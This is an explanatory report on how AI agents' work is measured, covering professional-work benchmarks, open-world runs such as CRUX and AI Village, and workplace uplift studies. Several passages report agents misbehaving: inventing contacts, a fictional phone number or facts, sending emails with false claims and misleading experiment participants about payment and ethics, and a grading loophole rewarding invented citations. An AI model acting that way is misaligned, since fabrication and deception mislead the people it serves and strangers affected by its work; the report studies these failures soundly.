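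At the launch in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 passed more criteria than any other model, but it passed every criterion on only 3% of tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model passed more than half of the criteria. The stronger models passed about 55% of the criteria that required only the instructions, and about 40% of those that required five or more files. Finding and combining scattered evidence, one form of organizational difficulty, evidently makes the work harder.

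According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the graders are three language models from different companies, and the same one always judges a given criterion. Using models from different companies limits the effect of any one judge favouring its own company's models. If a judge misreads a criterion, it treats every agent alike, but all the scores on that criterion will be wrong.

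The judges see the submitted work but not the source files it cites, and they are instructed to check only that citations are present, specific and properly formed. An agent could therefore invent a plausible email and get credit for citing it, unless another criterion exposes the false claim.

The headline score is an Elo rating, a system from chess in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The score combines rubric results with comparisons of analysis and presentation, which can favour different models. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that in July Opus 5 led on the rubric criteria and analysis but was about 40 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol on presentation.

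On the newest leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with an Elo rating of 1811, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 1796. By the usual chess formula, a 15-point lead means winning about 52% of comparisons, and the two models' margins of error overlap. Elo ratings also only measure how models compare with each other, so a record rating doesn't show whether a model now completes 3% of the tasks or 30%.

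JobBench, the set of tasks that workers wanted to delegate, averages 36 criteria per task. It groups related criteria into chains, and an agent earns a chain's marks only if it meets every criterion in it. An agent that reaches the right figure through a wrong inference therefore gets no marks for that chain.

To save money, the designers use Grok 4.1 Fast as the judge. Grading a full evaluation with it costs about $2, compared with about $40 with Claude Opus 4.5, and the two judges' overall scores differ by at most 0.7 points. This is good evidence that the cheaper judge can replace the more expensive one, but it doesn't show that either would agree with an experienced professional.

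JobBench also includes a task only if its trial agents, between them, passed more than 90% of the task's rubric items. This filter removes impossible tasks and faulty criteria, but it may remove good tasks that need an ability no current agent has.

### Preferred work that is still incomplete

An agent can do well in comparisons and rarely complete a task, because the two scores measure different things. Suppose Maya's colleagues want a sales report that meets 20 criteria, such as subtracting returned bicycles and using the current till codes. If an agent meets each criterion 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it meets all of them with probability

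0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

A human analyst who is as accurate as the agent would also complete 36% of her reports without a mistake. An expert comparing their reports should prefer each about half the time, but may prefer the agent's 70% of the time if its charts look better. The agent's 70% preference score and 36% complete-success rate would then both be correct.

If the designer groups the 20 criteria into four chains of five, the agent completes each chain 77% of the time (0.95⁵). The same reports would then score 95% by criterion, 77% by chain and 36% by task.

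The 36% also depends on the mistakes being independent. If the agent misses one criterion in every report, it meets 95% of the criteria but completes no reports. If it instead writes 19 perfect reports and one that fails every criterion, it still meets 95% of the criteria but completes 95% of the reports. A designer should therefore publish the complete-success rate as well as the average.

Strict counting only partly explains AA-Briefcase's 3%. The stronger models missed about half of the individual criteria, so many of their reports had more than one small flaw. But the launch results include no human professional, so they don't show how often a good consultant would meet every criterion.

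Neither measure suits every purpose. For a first draft that Maya will rewrite, her preference for the agent's version may be enough. If the report goes straight to the auditors, one wrong total can matter more than everything the agent did well.

### Which parts of a job the suites restore

The choice of assignments affects what a score means. For technical sales representatives, GDPval includes revising a price quotation from supplied references, while JobBench includes responding to a customer's request for bids using a site survey, internal prices, a product catalogue and a competitor's offer. GPT-5.4 scored 83.0% on GDPval and 38.9% on JobBench's main set. The difference reflects both the work and the scoring, since GDPval compares the agent's work with a person's and JobBench marks it against criteria.

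Progress on a benchmark is more likely to help workers if the benchmark is built from the duties they want to hand over. But workers may prefer to keep the decisions that need the most judgement, and the benchmark would then leave those decisions out.

| Suite | Who chose the task | Does history carry over? | Does feedback change later work? | Does anyone use the agent's result? | Who grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
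| GDPval | Experienced professionals | No | No | No | Experts in the occupation |
| RLI | A client who commissioned the work | No | No, though a critic agent prompts revisions within a project | No | Human evaluators |
| AA-Briefcase | Industry experts | Shared files do, but the agent's own earlier work doesn't | No | No | Panel of models |
| JobBench | Annotators, from duties workers want to delegate | No | No | No | One model |

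These suites capture taste more clearly than the other abilities, though only in part. GDPval's experts can reward a well-chosen structure, and RLI's evaluators can reject an ugly ring that matches the brief. AA-Briefcase's comparisons of analysis also reward good judgement if the model judges recognize it. JobBench captures little taste because each of its criteria is tied to a number, a reasoning step or a documented professional judgement.

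AA-Briefcase also tests part of project memory. The agent has to find old messages and decide which of two conflicting statements to use, but it starts each task without its own earlier submissions. For later weeks, Artificial Analysis may supply standard versions of the earlier work, so an agent that failed in week 1 can still attempt week 3. This keeps the comparison fair, but no agent has to deal with its own earlier mistakes. If Artificial Analysis let agents keep their own work, the test would be more like a real job, but results within a project would be even more strongly correlated.

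None of the four suites tests proactive task selection, because somebody has already chosen every assignment. They don't test long-horizon judgement or accountability either. A strategy report can win its comparison without any company following its advice, and the agent never has to explain advice that would have failed months later.

Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in a review of GDPval, RLI and APEX-Agents, another test of professional work. It expects AI to become more useful in practice as scores on these benchmarks rise. But it considers the tasks well defined and fairly self-contained, and therefore thinks high scores would suggest that people will delegate more of their work, not that AI can take over whole digital professions.

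Companies could prevent some misunderstandings by reporting four things separately. For the price quotation, they would be:

- the activity: revising a quotation
- the setting: all references supplied, one attempt, no contact with the customer
- the work product: a finished quotation
- the evaluated result: whether an expert considered it at least as good as a professional's

A headline such as "AI matches sales representatives" omits the setting and presents one activity as a whole occupation. Listing the four parts together shows that the test did not include finding the customer, negotiating the price or keeping the account.

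### The supply of qualified graders

Expert grading is hard to repeat for every new model. In GDPval, each model attempted each of 220 tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour each, which is less than the reported average, these would take one person about a year of full-time work. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of the professionals who applied to write tasks, and it needed experts in every occupation. RAND, a research organization, also says that the cost and slowness of expert grading limit large-scale evaluation, but it warns that model judges can be biased and disagree with experts.

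GDPval also has an automatic grader, which agrees with experts 66% of the time, 5 percentage points less than experts agree with each other. RLI's judge shows why a grader that worked on old models needs to be checked again on new ones. GDPval's grader also agreed less with experts when it assessed OpenAI's own stronger models, and OpenAI does not treat it as a full substitute for people.

Combining a model judge with expert checks could save expert time. If the judge accepts 18 of 100 projects, experts could check all 18 and a random sample of the other 82. They would catch the judge's false acceptances, which were the main problem in RLI, and estimate how much good work it had rejected. Every new model would still require experts, but for far fewer hours.

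The organizations that can afford this work often have an interest in the result. OpenAI designed GDPval and sells some of the models it tests, although the launch results it published ranked a competitor first. Scale Labs, which runs RLI's manual grading, belongs to Scale AI, which sells training data. Surge AI, which also sells training data, made one of the tests in Artificial Analysis' main index. Companies that sell training data can use low scores to argue that AI developers need more expert data, and rising scores to argue that the data works.

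These interests don't make the results wrong, and the companies also have the networks of professionals that a good test needs. But outsiders need a way to check the results, which conflicts with keeping the tasks secret. OpenAI has published GDPval's 220 tasks, so other researchers can inspect them, but developers can also train on them. OpenAI has already trained an experimental version of GPT-5 that did better on GDPval. Artificial Analysis keeps its 91 scored tasks private and publishes only a separate example project, which protects the test but means outsiders have to trust its criteria. An independent group of experts could inspect the private tasks and regrade a random sample without making the tasks public.

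## Long evaluations in the real world

Tests of professional work end when a grader has marked the result, so no client ever changes her mind or refuses to pay. Some researchers instead give an agent a long task among real websites, customers and rules, and then read the record of what it did. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, call these tests open-world evaluations and give five criteria for recognizing them:

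- The agent works with live users, services or platforms.
- The task would take a person days or weeks, and its steps depend on one another.
- There is only one task, or a few, so researchers can examine each closely.
- People may step in when an obstacle has nothing to do with the ability under test.
- Researchers judge the agent mainly by reading its logs, which record its actions and reasoning.

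An evaluation doesn't have to meet all five. For example, the list includes an experiment in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler (a program that turns C code into a form computers can run), even though the agents worked in a closed environment.

Benchmarks can overstate what agents can do, because companies can train on gradable tasks and designers leave out many of the complications of real work. But they can also understate it. An agent collecting prices from a supplier's website may meet a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors, and fail the task even if it could have done everything else. A researcher can solve the puzzle for the agent in one run, but not in hundreds. Large budgets are also impractical for a benchmark. The compiler cost about $20,000, and few designers could pay that for every task. Kapoor and colleagues want to know the most an agent can achieve with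 enough money and help, because an ability that is expensive today may soon be widespread.

This freedom makes the results easy to misread, so they propose that researchers state which ability they are measuring, rehearse the set-up, and report the cost. Researchers should also record when, why and how people helped, analyse and publish the logs, and have a second agent watch for trouble during the run.

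The compiler shows why the first rule matters. It could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and it passed 99% of a demanding test suite. But it produced inefficient programs, and once its own code reached about 100,000 lines, fixes began to break working features. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work compressed into days, while critics compared the compiler with what a competent engineer would deliver. Both views were reasonable because it was unclear whether the experiment was meant to test long work toward a clear goal or the ability to produce usable software.

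### Publishing an iPhone app

Kapoor and colleagues set up a project called CRUX to run open-world evaluations regularly. In the first, an agent had to build an iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. The researchers kept the app simple because they were more interested in the publishing process, which includes security certificates, a public privacy policy, compliance forms and a review by Apple.

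The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. It had a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. Setup took about eight hours of staff time and $50. The researchers rehearsed twice, stopping before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers. They also told the agent that it was in an evaluation and that avoidable requests for help would count against it.

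The agent took about 45 minutes to write an app for breathing exercises, put a privacy policy online, fill in the forms and submit everything. It then kept checking for Apple's decision. Apple approved the app ten days later.

People stepped in five times. Four times, the reason had little to do with the agent's ability. Apple blocks automated clicks on some security dialogs, the researchers required their own approval before release, and OpenClaw crashed once. The fifth intervention was avoidable. The agent asked for help because it could not find login details it had received earlier. A team member suggested reusing them, and the agent then found a stored access key that let it continue without logging in.

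The researchers found the agent's other error only when they read the logs. On Apple's form, the agent had entered a phone number reserved for fictional use. It could have asked for a real number, as it did for the login details, but the warning about avoidable requests may have encouraged it to invent a number instead. Kapoor and colleagues consider this kind of influence less of a problem in a test of ability, but it makes the run weak evidence of whether an agent asks when it should.

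The whole run cost about $1,000. Development and submission cost $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking for Apple's reply. The agent noticed the expense and, without being told to, passed the checks to helper agents and shortened its daily notes, which cut the cost from $35 to $3 an hour. At the original rate, ten days of waiting would have cost $8,400.

The experiment shows that an agent can keep working toward a goal for ten days and resume after an interruption. But the agent spent more than 99% of that time waiting, so the run provides little evidence about whether it could make difficult decisions for ten days. Apple raised no substantive objections, so the agent never had to understand a rejection and revise its work. Approval was also a weak sign of quality, since the app has a sound switch that does nothing and its picture in the store has obvious formatting errors. Nobody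 tested whether the agent could look after the app once people were using it.

### Six days on an unpublished question

A researcher has to decide for herself when a question is settled, whereas anyone can check whether an app is in the store. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on this kind of work. They gave it a central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the findings. Each paper's authors, who had already spent months on the question, reviewed the agent's answer as they would a conference submission.

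The first question was whether changing a language model's weights can control its personality traits separately. The second was how to build an alarm for when a type of model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8, again in OpenClaw, had $3,000 for its own running costs, extra credits for experiments, and five days, which the researchers later extended to six. It could send its drafts to outside AI reviewing tools and to a helper agent that saw only the finished paper.

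| Criterion | Personality traits | Accuracy alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

Both reviewers found the writing hard to follow and the experiments poorly justified. In the first paper, the agent picked the traits by hand. It trained the model on text typical of a trait and measured the trait mainly by counting typical words, so the measure was partly circular. In the second, it tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". Both papers also exceeded the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

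The agents did all the engineering themselves, including repairing crashing machines and running hundreds of experiments. The reviewers thought the agents' first ideas resembled the reviewers' own early approaches. But when those ideas gave weak results, the agents stopped exploring too early. The personality agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The alarm agent dropped six approaches within 14 hours and never resumed the search, though it had more than 100 hours left.

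The helper agent never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Claude agents had done far better on Anthropic's problem of supervising a stronger model, where they had a score to raise and closed 97% of the gap. Here they needed tactical taste to work out whether a poor result meant a bad idea or a badly designed experiment.

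The scaffold could have been at fault, since a bug in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts in one run and five in the other. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent found real data to test its alarm on, whereas Claude had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. But its experiments were again too small, it contributed nothing new, and it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. The two agents managed their money badly in opposite ways, so a single fault in one scaffold is a less likely explanation.

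The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But a circular measure is a flaw regardless of the reviewers' biases, and Kirgis and colleagues have released the reviews so that others can judge. A more serious concern is that the agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had found no answer. This may have pushed the alarm agent to exaggerate its negative claim.

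Two questions are also a small sample of AI research, and stronger models have appeared since. The researchers could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic limits its abilities in advanced AI research. They plan to repeat the experiment with more papers and newer models.

Before the runs, twelve collaborators predicted the results. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, and most expected creativity and judgement to be the main obstacle. They were much too pessimistic about the engineering. Of the eleven who predicted whether an agent would get stuck in errors it couldn't fix, nine expected this to happen, but neither agent did.

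### Goals without a plan

Unlike the research agents, which received a precise question, agents in AI Village, a project run by AI Digest, get a goal such as raising money for charity and have to work out what to do. Between April and December 2025, staff set 16 goals for 19 models. Each agent had its own computer, internet access, a memory and a group chat with the others. Each goal ran for 20 to 80 hours.

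At first, outsiders could join the chat, and with their help the agents raised about $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to an event in a park. Staff later closed the chat to outsiders and stepped in mainly when an agent gave up or had a technical problem it couldn't solve. The agents then recruited 39 people for an experiment they designed, although it had no control group. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 98 subscribers for its blog in a week. Viewers of the project were often the agents' audience and customers, so a business without that publicity might have done worse.

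Several failures were poor choices of what to work on. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 spent weeks on spreadsheets instead of their goals. o3 also invented a list of 93 contacts, which the other agents treated as real, losing more than eight hours. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept clicking in the wrong place, concluded it was trapped and published a plea for help.

Models from late 2025 did better. Staff had not seen GPT-5.2 get sidetracked by spreadsheets or invent resources, and Claude Opus 4.5 built 18 exhibits for an online museum, compared with Claude Sonnet 3.7's eight. But the newer agents often became less effective after finishing the most obvious tasks, when they needed to find more work on their own.

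It is hard to tell how much of this behaviour comes from the models themselves, because the Village has only one copy of each and each copy's memory affects what it does next. Gemini 2.5 Pro noted many interface errors and came to expect more, so it attributed its own misclicks to the software. A copy without that memory might have behaved differently.

### Keeping a shop

Running a shop also means dealing with the results of earlier decisions. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), run with Andon Labs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. According to the instructions quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, the agent had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claude chose and ordered the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. It lost money because it planned poorly, invented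 facts and gave excessive discounts.

In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models, added software for keeping customer records and opened shops in New York and London. Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. But it kept changing the software throughout, so the improvement can't be attributed to the newer models alone. The Decoder attributes the profits to better software and more bureaucracy, and notes that the agent still made legal errors and remained easy to manipulate. Staff at the Wall Street Journal, who were looking for weaknesses, talked it into giving stock away. Simulated customers try only what a designer has thought of.

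Andon Labs went further in April 2026 with Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the owners gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It also made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders, including one for candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) reports that by June the original experiment had grown into AI-run stores and cafés.

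The shop's three-year lease is long enough for early choices of staff and stock to succeed or fail, so the shop could provide evidence about long-horizon judgement. That evidence will be hard to interpret if Andon Labs replaces the model or the software during the lease.

In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna called itself the shop's de facto chief executive and said its success or failure "is on me". That isn't enough for accountability by Bovens's definition, because Luna can explain an order for too many candles but the owners lose the money. Luna also mentioned advisers at Andon Labs who help with some things, so nobody could tell from a good result who had made the decisive choices unless somebody recorded the advisers' input.

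### What one run can establish

In the CRUX experiment, an agent got a simple app through Apple's review with a little help. This shows that the task is possible under the conditions of that run, but not how often an agent would succeed, since a single success is compatible with a success rate as low as 5% (at 95% confidence).

If an agent succeeded on only one attempt in 20, a business with one app to publish would be foolish to rely on it, but a spammer could keep trying. At $25 per submission, each approved app would cost the spammer about $500, not counting the cost of checking for replies. The result was therefore a useful warning for Apple, and Kapoor and colleagues informed the company four weeks before they published. They accept that a best-case demonstration is weak evidence of reliability, and recommend that researchers report success rates over many attempts or per dollar where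 they can afford to.

Published successes can also be a biased sample. If ten teams try a task on which agents succeed 20% of the time, there is an 89% chance that at least one team will have a success to publish. A single failure can understate what agents can do, because a better scaffold or a newer model may succeed. The two rejected papers are good evidence that those agents lacked judgement on those questions, but they don't show that agents in general can't do open-ended research.

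Researchers also choose the tasks, and may favour ones that suit their expectations. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. In response, they involve people who disagree, collect predictions in advance and invite critics to help design later studies. These steps can expose a bias, but they don't make two papers representative of a field.

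The method allows operators to help because it aims to find the most an agent can do. Kapoor and colleagues argue that a full record lets readers judge how much the agent did alone, though they admit that blaming the crash on OpenClaw was a judgement call. Readers can easily discount help with a CAPTCHA, but the extra day given to the research agents and the request to make their papers more readable are harder to discount, because noticing that a draft isn't ready is part of a researcher's job.

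These evaluations also can't rank models, since two runs of the same agent may differ more than two agents do. Kapoor and colleagues accept this limitation for the sake of realism, because standard conditions are part of what makes benchmarks unrealistic. Repeating a task a year later doesn't measure progress cleanly either, because by then the internet contains more solutions, possibly including the published logs of the first run.

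Finally, a mistake in the real world can affect people who never agreed to take part. Claude agents in AI Village tried to send about 300 emails, most of them containing false claims such as invented partnerships with charities, and dozens arrived. Staff also had to stop agents from misleading the participants in their experiment about payment and ethical approval. Kapoor and colleagues recommend live monitoring for this reason, and AI Village now tells its agents not to send unsolicited messages. The instruction protects strangers, but the Village can no longer observe whether an agent would have held back without it.

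## Measuring AI's contribution inside real workplaces

A company that uses agents every day already has the colleagues, history and consequences that researchers have to arrange for an open-world evaluation. Researchers can therefore study the company itself and ask how much more it achieves because of AI. They call this uplift, meaning how much faster or better people work with AI than without it.

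Uplift measures how much an organization gains from AI, which can differ from how capable its agent is. A mediocre agent may save Maya's company a lot of time if she catches its mistakes quickly, while an excellent one saves almost none if every change waits two weeks for approval. Measuring uplift also requires a comparison with how the same quarter would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe. Researchers estimate uplift from randomized experiments, output records, staff opinions, and ratings of who led each piece of work.

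### Experiments that developers no longer want to join

In early 2025, METR ran an experiment with 16 experienced open-source developers. They chose work from their own to-do lists and split it into tasks of an hour or two, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of the 246 tasks. The developers expected AI to make them faster, but tasks took 19% longer with it (interval 2% to 39%). The tools they used are now badly out of date.

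METR (2026) describes a second experiment, begun in August 2025 with newer tools. The data cover more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first experiment. With AI, those ten needed 18% less time per task, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The newcomers needed 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include no effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to join, since they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

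A few missing tasks can change the result a great deal. Say Maya has eight tasks that take 2 hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and two that take 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. If she submits only the first eight, AI saves 10% of her time. Over all ten, it saves

1 − (8 × 1.8 + 2 × 2) / (8 × 2 + 2 × 20) ≈ 67%.

However, the second figure may be too high. If Maya would never have spent 20 hours on either of the larger tasks, AI has given her two extra results rather than saved her 36 hours, and those results may be worth much less than 36 hours of her work.

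The developers also had trouble reporting their hours. Many worked on something unrelated while an agent was running. If an agent spends an hour on the loading program and Maya answers the buyers' emails for 50 minutes of it, she could report either 10 minutes or 60 for the program. Some developers wrote more tests or documentation under one condition than the other, and one finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden.

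METR thinks its estimates are probably too low and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reweights the results to explore how the missing developers and tasks might have changed them. With values deliberately chosen to favour high speedups, the estimated speedup rises from about 6% overall in the original data to about 20%. The adjustment is a test of assumptions, not a best guess. It uses only the tasks that people submitted, so it can't estimate the speedup on tasks unlike any of them.

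METR is considering several other designs, each of which solves one problem but creates another. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI on all tasks would give them less reason to hold back particular tasks, but even fewer AI enthusiasts would join and the result would be less precise. Giving everyone the same fixed task would stop developers from choosing their tasks, but someone would again have to simplify real work into a test.

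Experiments like METR's provide the best evidence that AI caused a change in speed, but much less evidence about the abilities a job requires. An agent's poor project memory might appear as time the developer spends explaining the project, and its poor taste as time spent rewriting its code. But the developer chooses every task before METR assigns a condition, so the experiment can't show whether an agent would have chosen well. The experiment also ends when the task does, and the developer is accountable for the code in both conditions. METR has published the data from both experiments, so outsiders can check the calculations.

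### From more code to more software

Researchers can study output records without asking anyone to give up AI. In a study of 802 developers, He and colleagues found that the number of pull requests was 2.09 times the baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%.

An effect can shrink this much even if every line of the additional code is good. Before a new version reaches its users, people have to decide what it should do, review the code, test it and approve it. If writing code takes 36% of the total time and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, the team can release

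1 / (0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8) ≈ 1.30

times as many versions. The 36% is an assumption chosen to match the reported result, but it isn't an implausible one. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law: the parts of a process that have not sped up determine how fast the whole can go. Anthropic reports that human review of code became a bottleneck of this kind after its staff began to produce more code.

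Other explanations would mean something different for the company. Agents may write longer code for the same function, or a developer may split one change into three pull requests, which raises activity without adding useful work. A team may abandon much of what its agents write. Or it may put more improvements into each release, in which case 30% understates the benefit. Counting activity and releases can't distinguish these cases, so a researcher would have to look at what the releases contain.

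Anthropic's own figures have the same weakness. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. It also attributes more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026 to Claude. That share indicates who wrote the lines, but a person may have specified each function in detail or only asked for a result.

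A change that users notice is more informative. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not have happened otherwise, so the benefit was fewer errors rather than four years of saved salary. Somebody could estimate the value of that reduction from failed requests and customer complaints.

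Output records could show some of the abilities that tests leave out if companies kept the right details. A record of who first proposed each fix would be evidence of proactive task selection. A record of whether colleagues had to undo a redesign a year later would be evidence about long-horizon judgement, although the credit assignment problem would remain. It is also hard to isolate AI's effect on output, because deadlines and new products affect output too, and the busiest developers tend to adopt AI first. Outsiders can count changes in public code themselves, but they can't check how many lines Anthropic's engineers merged.

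### What staff believe and what their sessions show

Employees can judge the value of work, which a line count doesn't measure. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, so the estimate excludes the extra work that AI makes worthwhile.

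Producing four times as much in the same hours means spending 75% less time on each piece of work. The returning developers in METR's second experiment spent 18% less, which corresponds to 1.22 times as much output. Some of the difference may be real, because Anthropic's researchers had a newer model and worked at a company organized around it. METR's figure is also probably too low. But the poll's estimate is probably too high, as Anthropic itself says. It suspects that many respondents did not think carefully about biases or the exact definition, and it cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate their gains. The company also says that early claims of major contributions by its AI turned out to be overstated when examined.

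People may also underestimate AI's benefit once they get used to it, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out. They may stop reporting a task that AI has taken over completely, because they no longer think of it as part of their job. If an agent has checked the nightly load for a year, Maya may forget to count the hour a day she used to spend on it.

Even a correct estimate of output per person would not measure the pace of AI progress. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that doubling this pace would take far more than a doubling of productivity, because each additional unit of research effort achieves less than the last. For illustration, if the pace were proportional to effort raised to the power 0.3, four times the effort would raise it by about 52%, and doubling it would take about ten times the effort. A different exponent would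 give very different answers, and a staff survey can't determine which exponent is right.

Faster progress doesn't by itself prove that AI caused it. Mythos Preview improved on earlier models by more than the previous trend predicted, but Anthropic concluded that the extra gain came from other causes. Anthropic treats the overall pace as a way to rule out a large contribution by AI. If progress has not accelerated, AI can't have accelerated it much, but if it has, the cause still has to be established.

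Records of how staff use AI rely less on their opinions. Anthropic sorts its employees' coding sessions by difficulty and has a Claude model judge each one. A session counts as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. In one of these sessions, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computers, and in about two hours Claude found the obscure debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days.

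The judge depends heavily on what the user noticed. Suppose agents succeed in 60% of sessions. If users notice and correct nine failures in ten, a judge that relies on those corrections will record 64% of sessions as successes. If users come to trust the agent and notice only half of the failures, the judge will record 80%, and the agent will seem to have improved although it has not changed. Anthropic also warns that changes in the workload can change the success rate in the short term. Engineers may learn to write clearer requests, or give agents different problems once they know what the agents are good at.

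A METR note describes how Amy Deng used 5,305 transcripts of METR staff working with Claude Code to investigate whether such records could put an upper limit on productivity gains. Like Maya's 67%, estimates from transcripts tend to be too high because they can include work that nobody would have done by hand.

Sessions on open-ended problems can show an agent's tactical taste, such as when it drops a wrong explanation for a crash. A long enough record could also show whether agents keep forgetting what a project has already settled. But a session begins when a person asks for something, so it provides little evidence about an agent's ability to choose what to work on, and it usually ends long before anyone knows the consequences of the work. Outsiders can repeat a survey if a company lets them question its staff, but they would need access to private code and conversations to check the session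 scores.

### Who led the work

None of these methods directly measures how much of a job people have handed over to AI. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes measuring this with a list of the tasks in AI research and a scale for rating each one. O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 American jobs, but its task descriptions are too broad for this purpose. Epoch's list has more than sixty tasks in six categories, from choosing ideas to monitoring training runs. Epoch split a task wherever it thought AI would automate the parts at very different times, and took particular care with tasks that need taste. The table applies the scale to Maya's faster loading program.

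| Level | Role of AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Maya writes the program herself |
| 1 | Marginal | An AI looks up a command for her |
| 2 | Assists | It writes some functions, and she drives the work and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | It writes large parts under her close direction, and she makes the decisions and joins the parts |
| 4 | Leads | She asks for a faster load, it does most of the work, and she corrects its course and approves the result |
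| 5 | Autonomous | It notices that the load is slow, then writes, tests and installs the new program without her |

Anthropic applied this scale to its own research and development, using internal records such as Slack messages to build what it calls its R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

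At level 4, where the AI "leads", a person still chooses the task, supervises the work and approves the result. Only level 5 requires an AI to identify a problem and decide what to do about it, so the zero at that level is the index's most direct evidence on proactive task selection. That result is consistent with Anthropic's statement in June that large gaps remained in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue.

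The 26% also depends on what counts as a piece of work. If an agent leads eight one-hour repairs in a month while Maya leads two 16-hour redesigns, the agent has led 80% of the pieces but only 20% of the hours. Neither percentage reflects that the redesigns may matter more to the company than all the repairs together. An average over every kind of research also hides differences between tasks. Claude might lead half of the engineering and none of the decisions about what to study, and a separate figure for each task on Epoch's list would show this.

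The results also depend on who does the rating. Epoch calls its own ratings "quite subjective", and the line between close direction and a high-level request is hard to draw. Nearly two thirds of Anthropic's work was at level 3. If a slightly more generous rater moved a tenth of that work to level 4, the share that Claude led would rise from 26% to about 32%. Anthropic used its own models to rate the records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

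Records can also change while the work stays the same. Epoch published its scale in June, so Anthropic must have applied it to February's work afterwards. An agent logs everything it does in detail, but two researchers may settle a difficult question over lunch and write nothing down. As a company moves more work to agents, its records will contain more of what the agents did and perhaps less of what people decided. Even so, a jump from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large for borderline ratings alone to explain, unless the raters' standard also changed.

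Anthropic uses a percentage, while OpenAI uses a threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people still directing it and setting the priorities. Help Net Security reported that the agents had needed human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

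That figure and Anthropic's 76% are not comparable, because the companies define success differently. If an agent rebuilt the loading program from a short request and Maya corrected it once along the way, Anthropic's session judge would record a failure because of the correction. OpenAI could record a success with human intervention. On Epoch's scale, the agent would have led the work, because level 4 allows a person to correct its course. A company could therefore report a low success rate and a high share of AI-led work from the same month of records.

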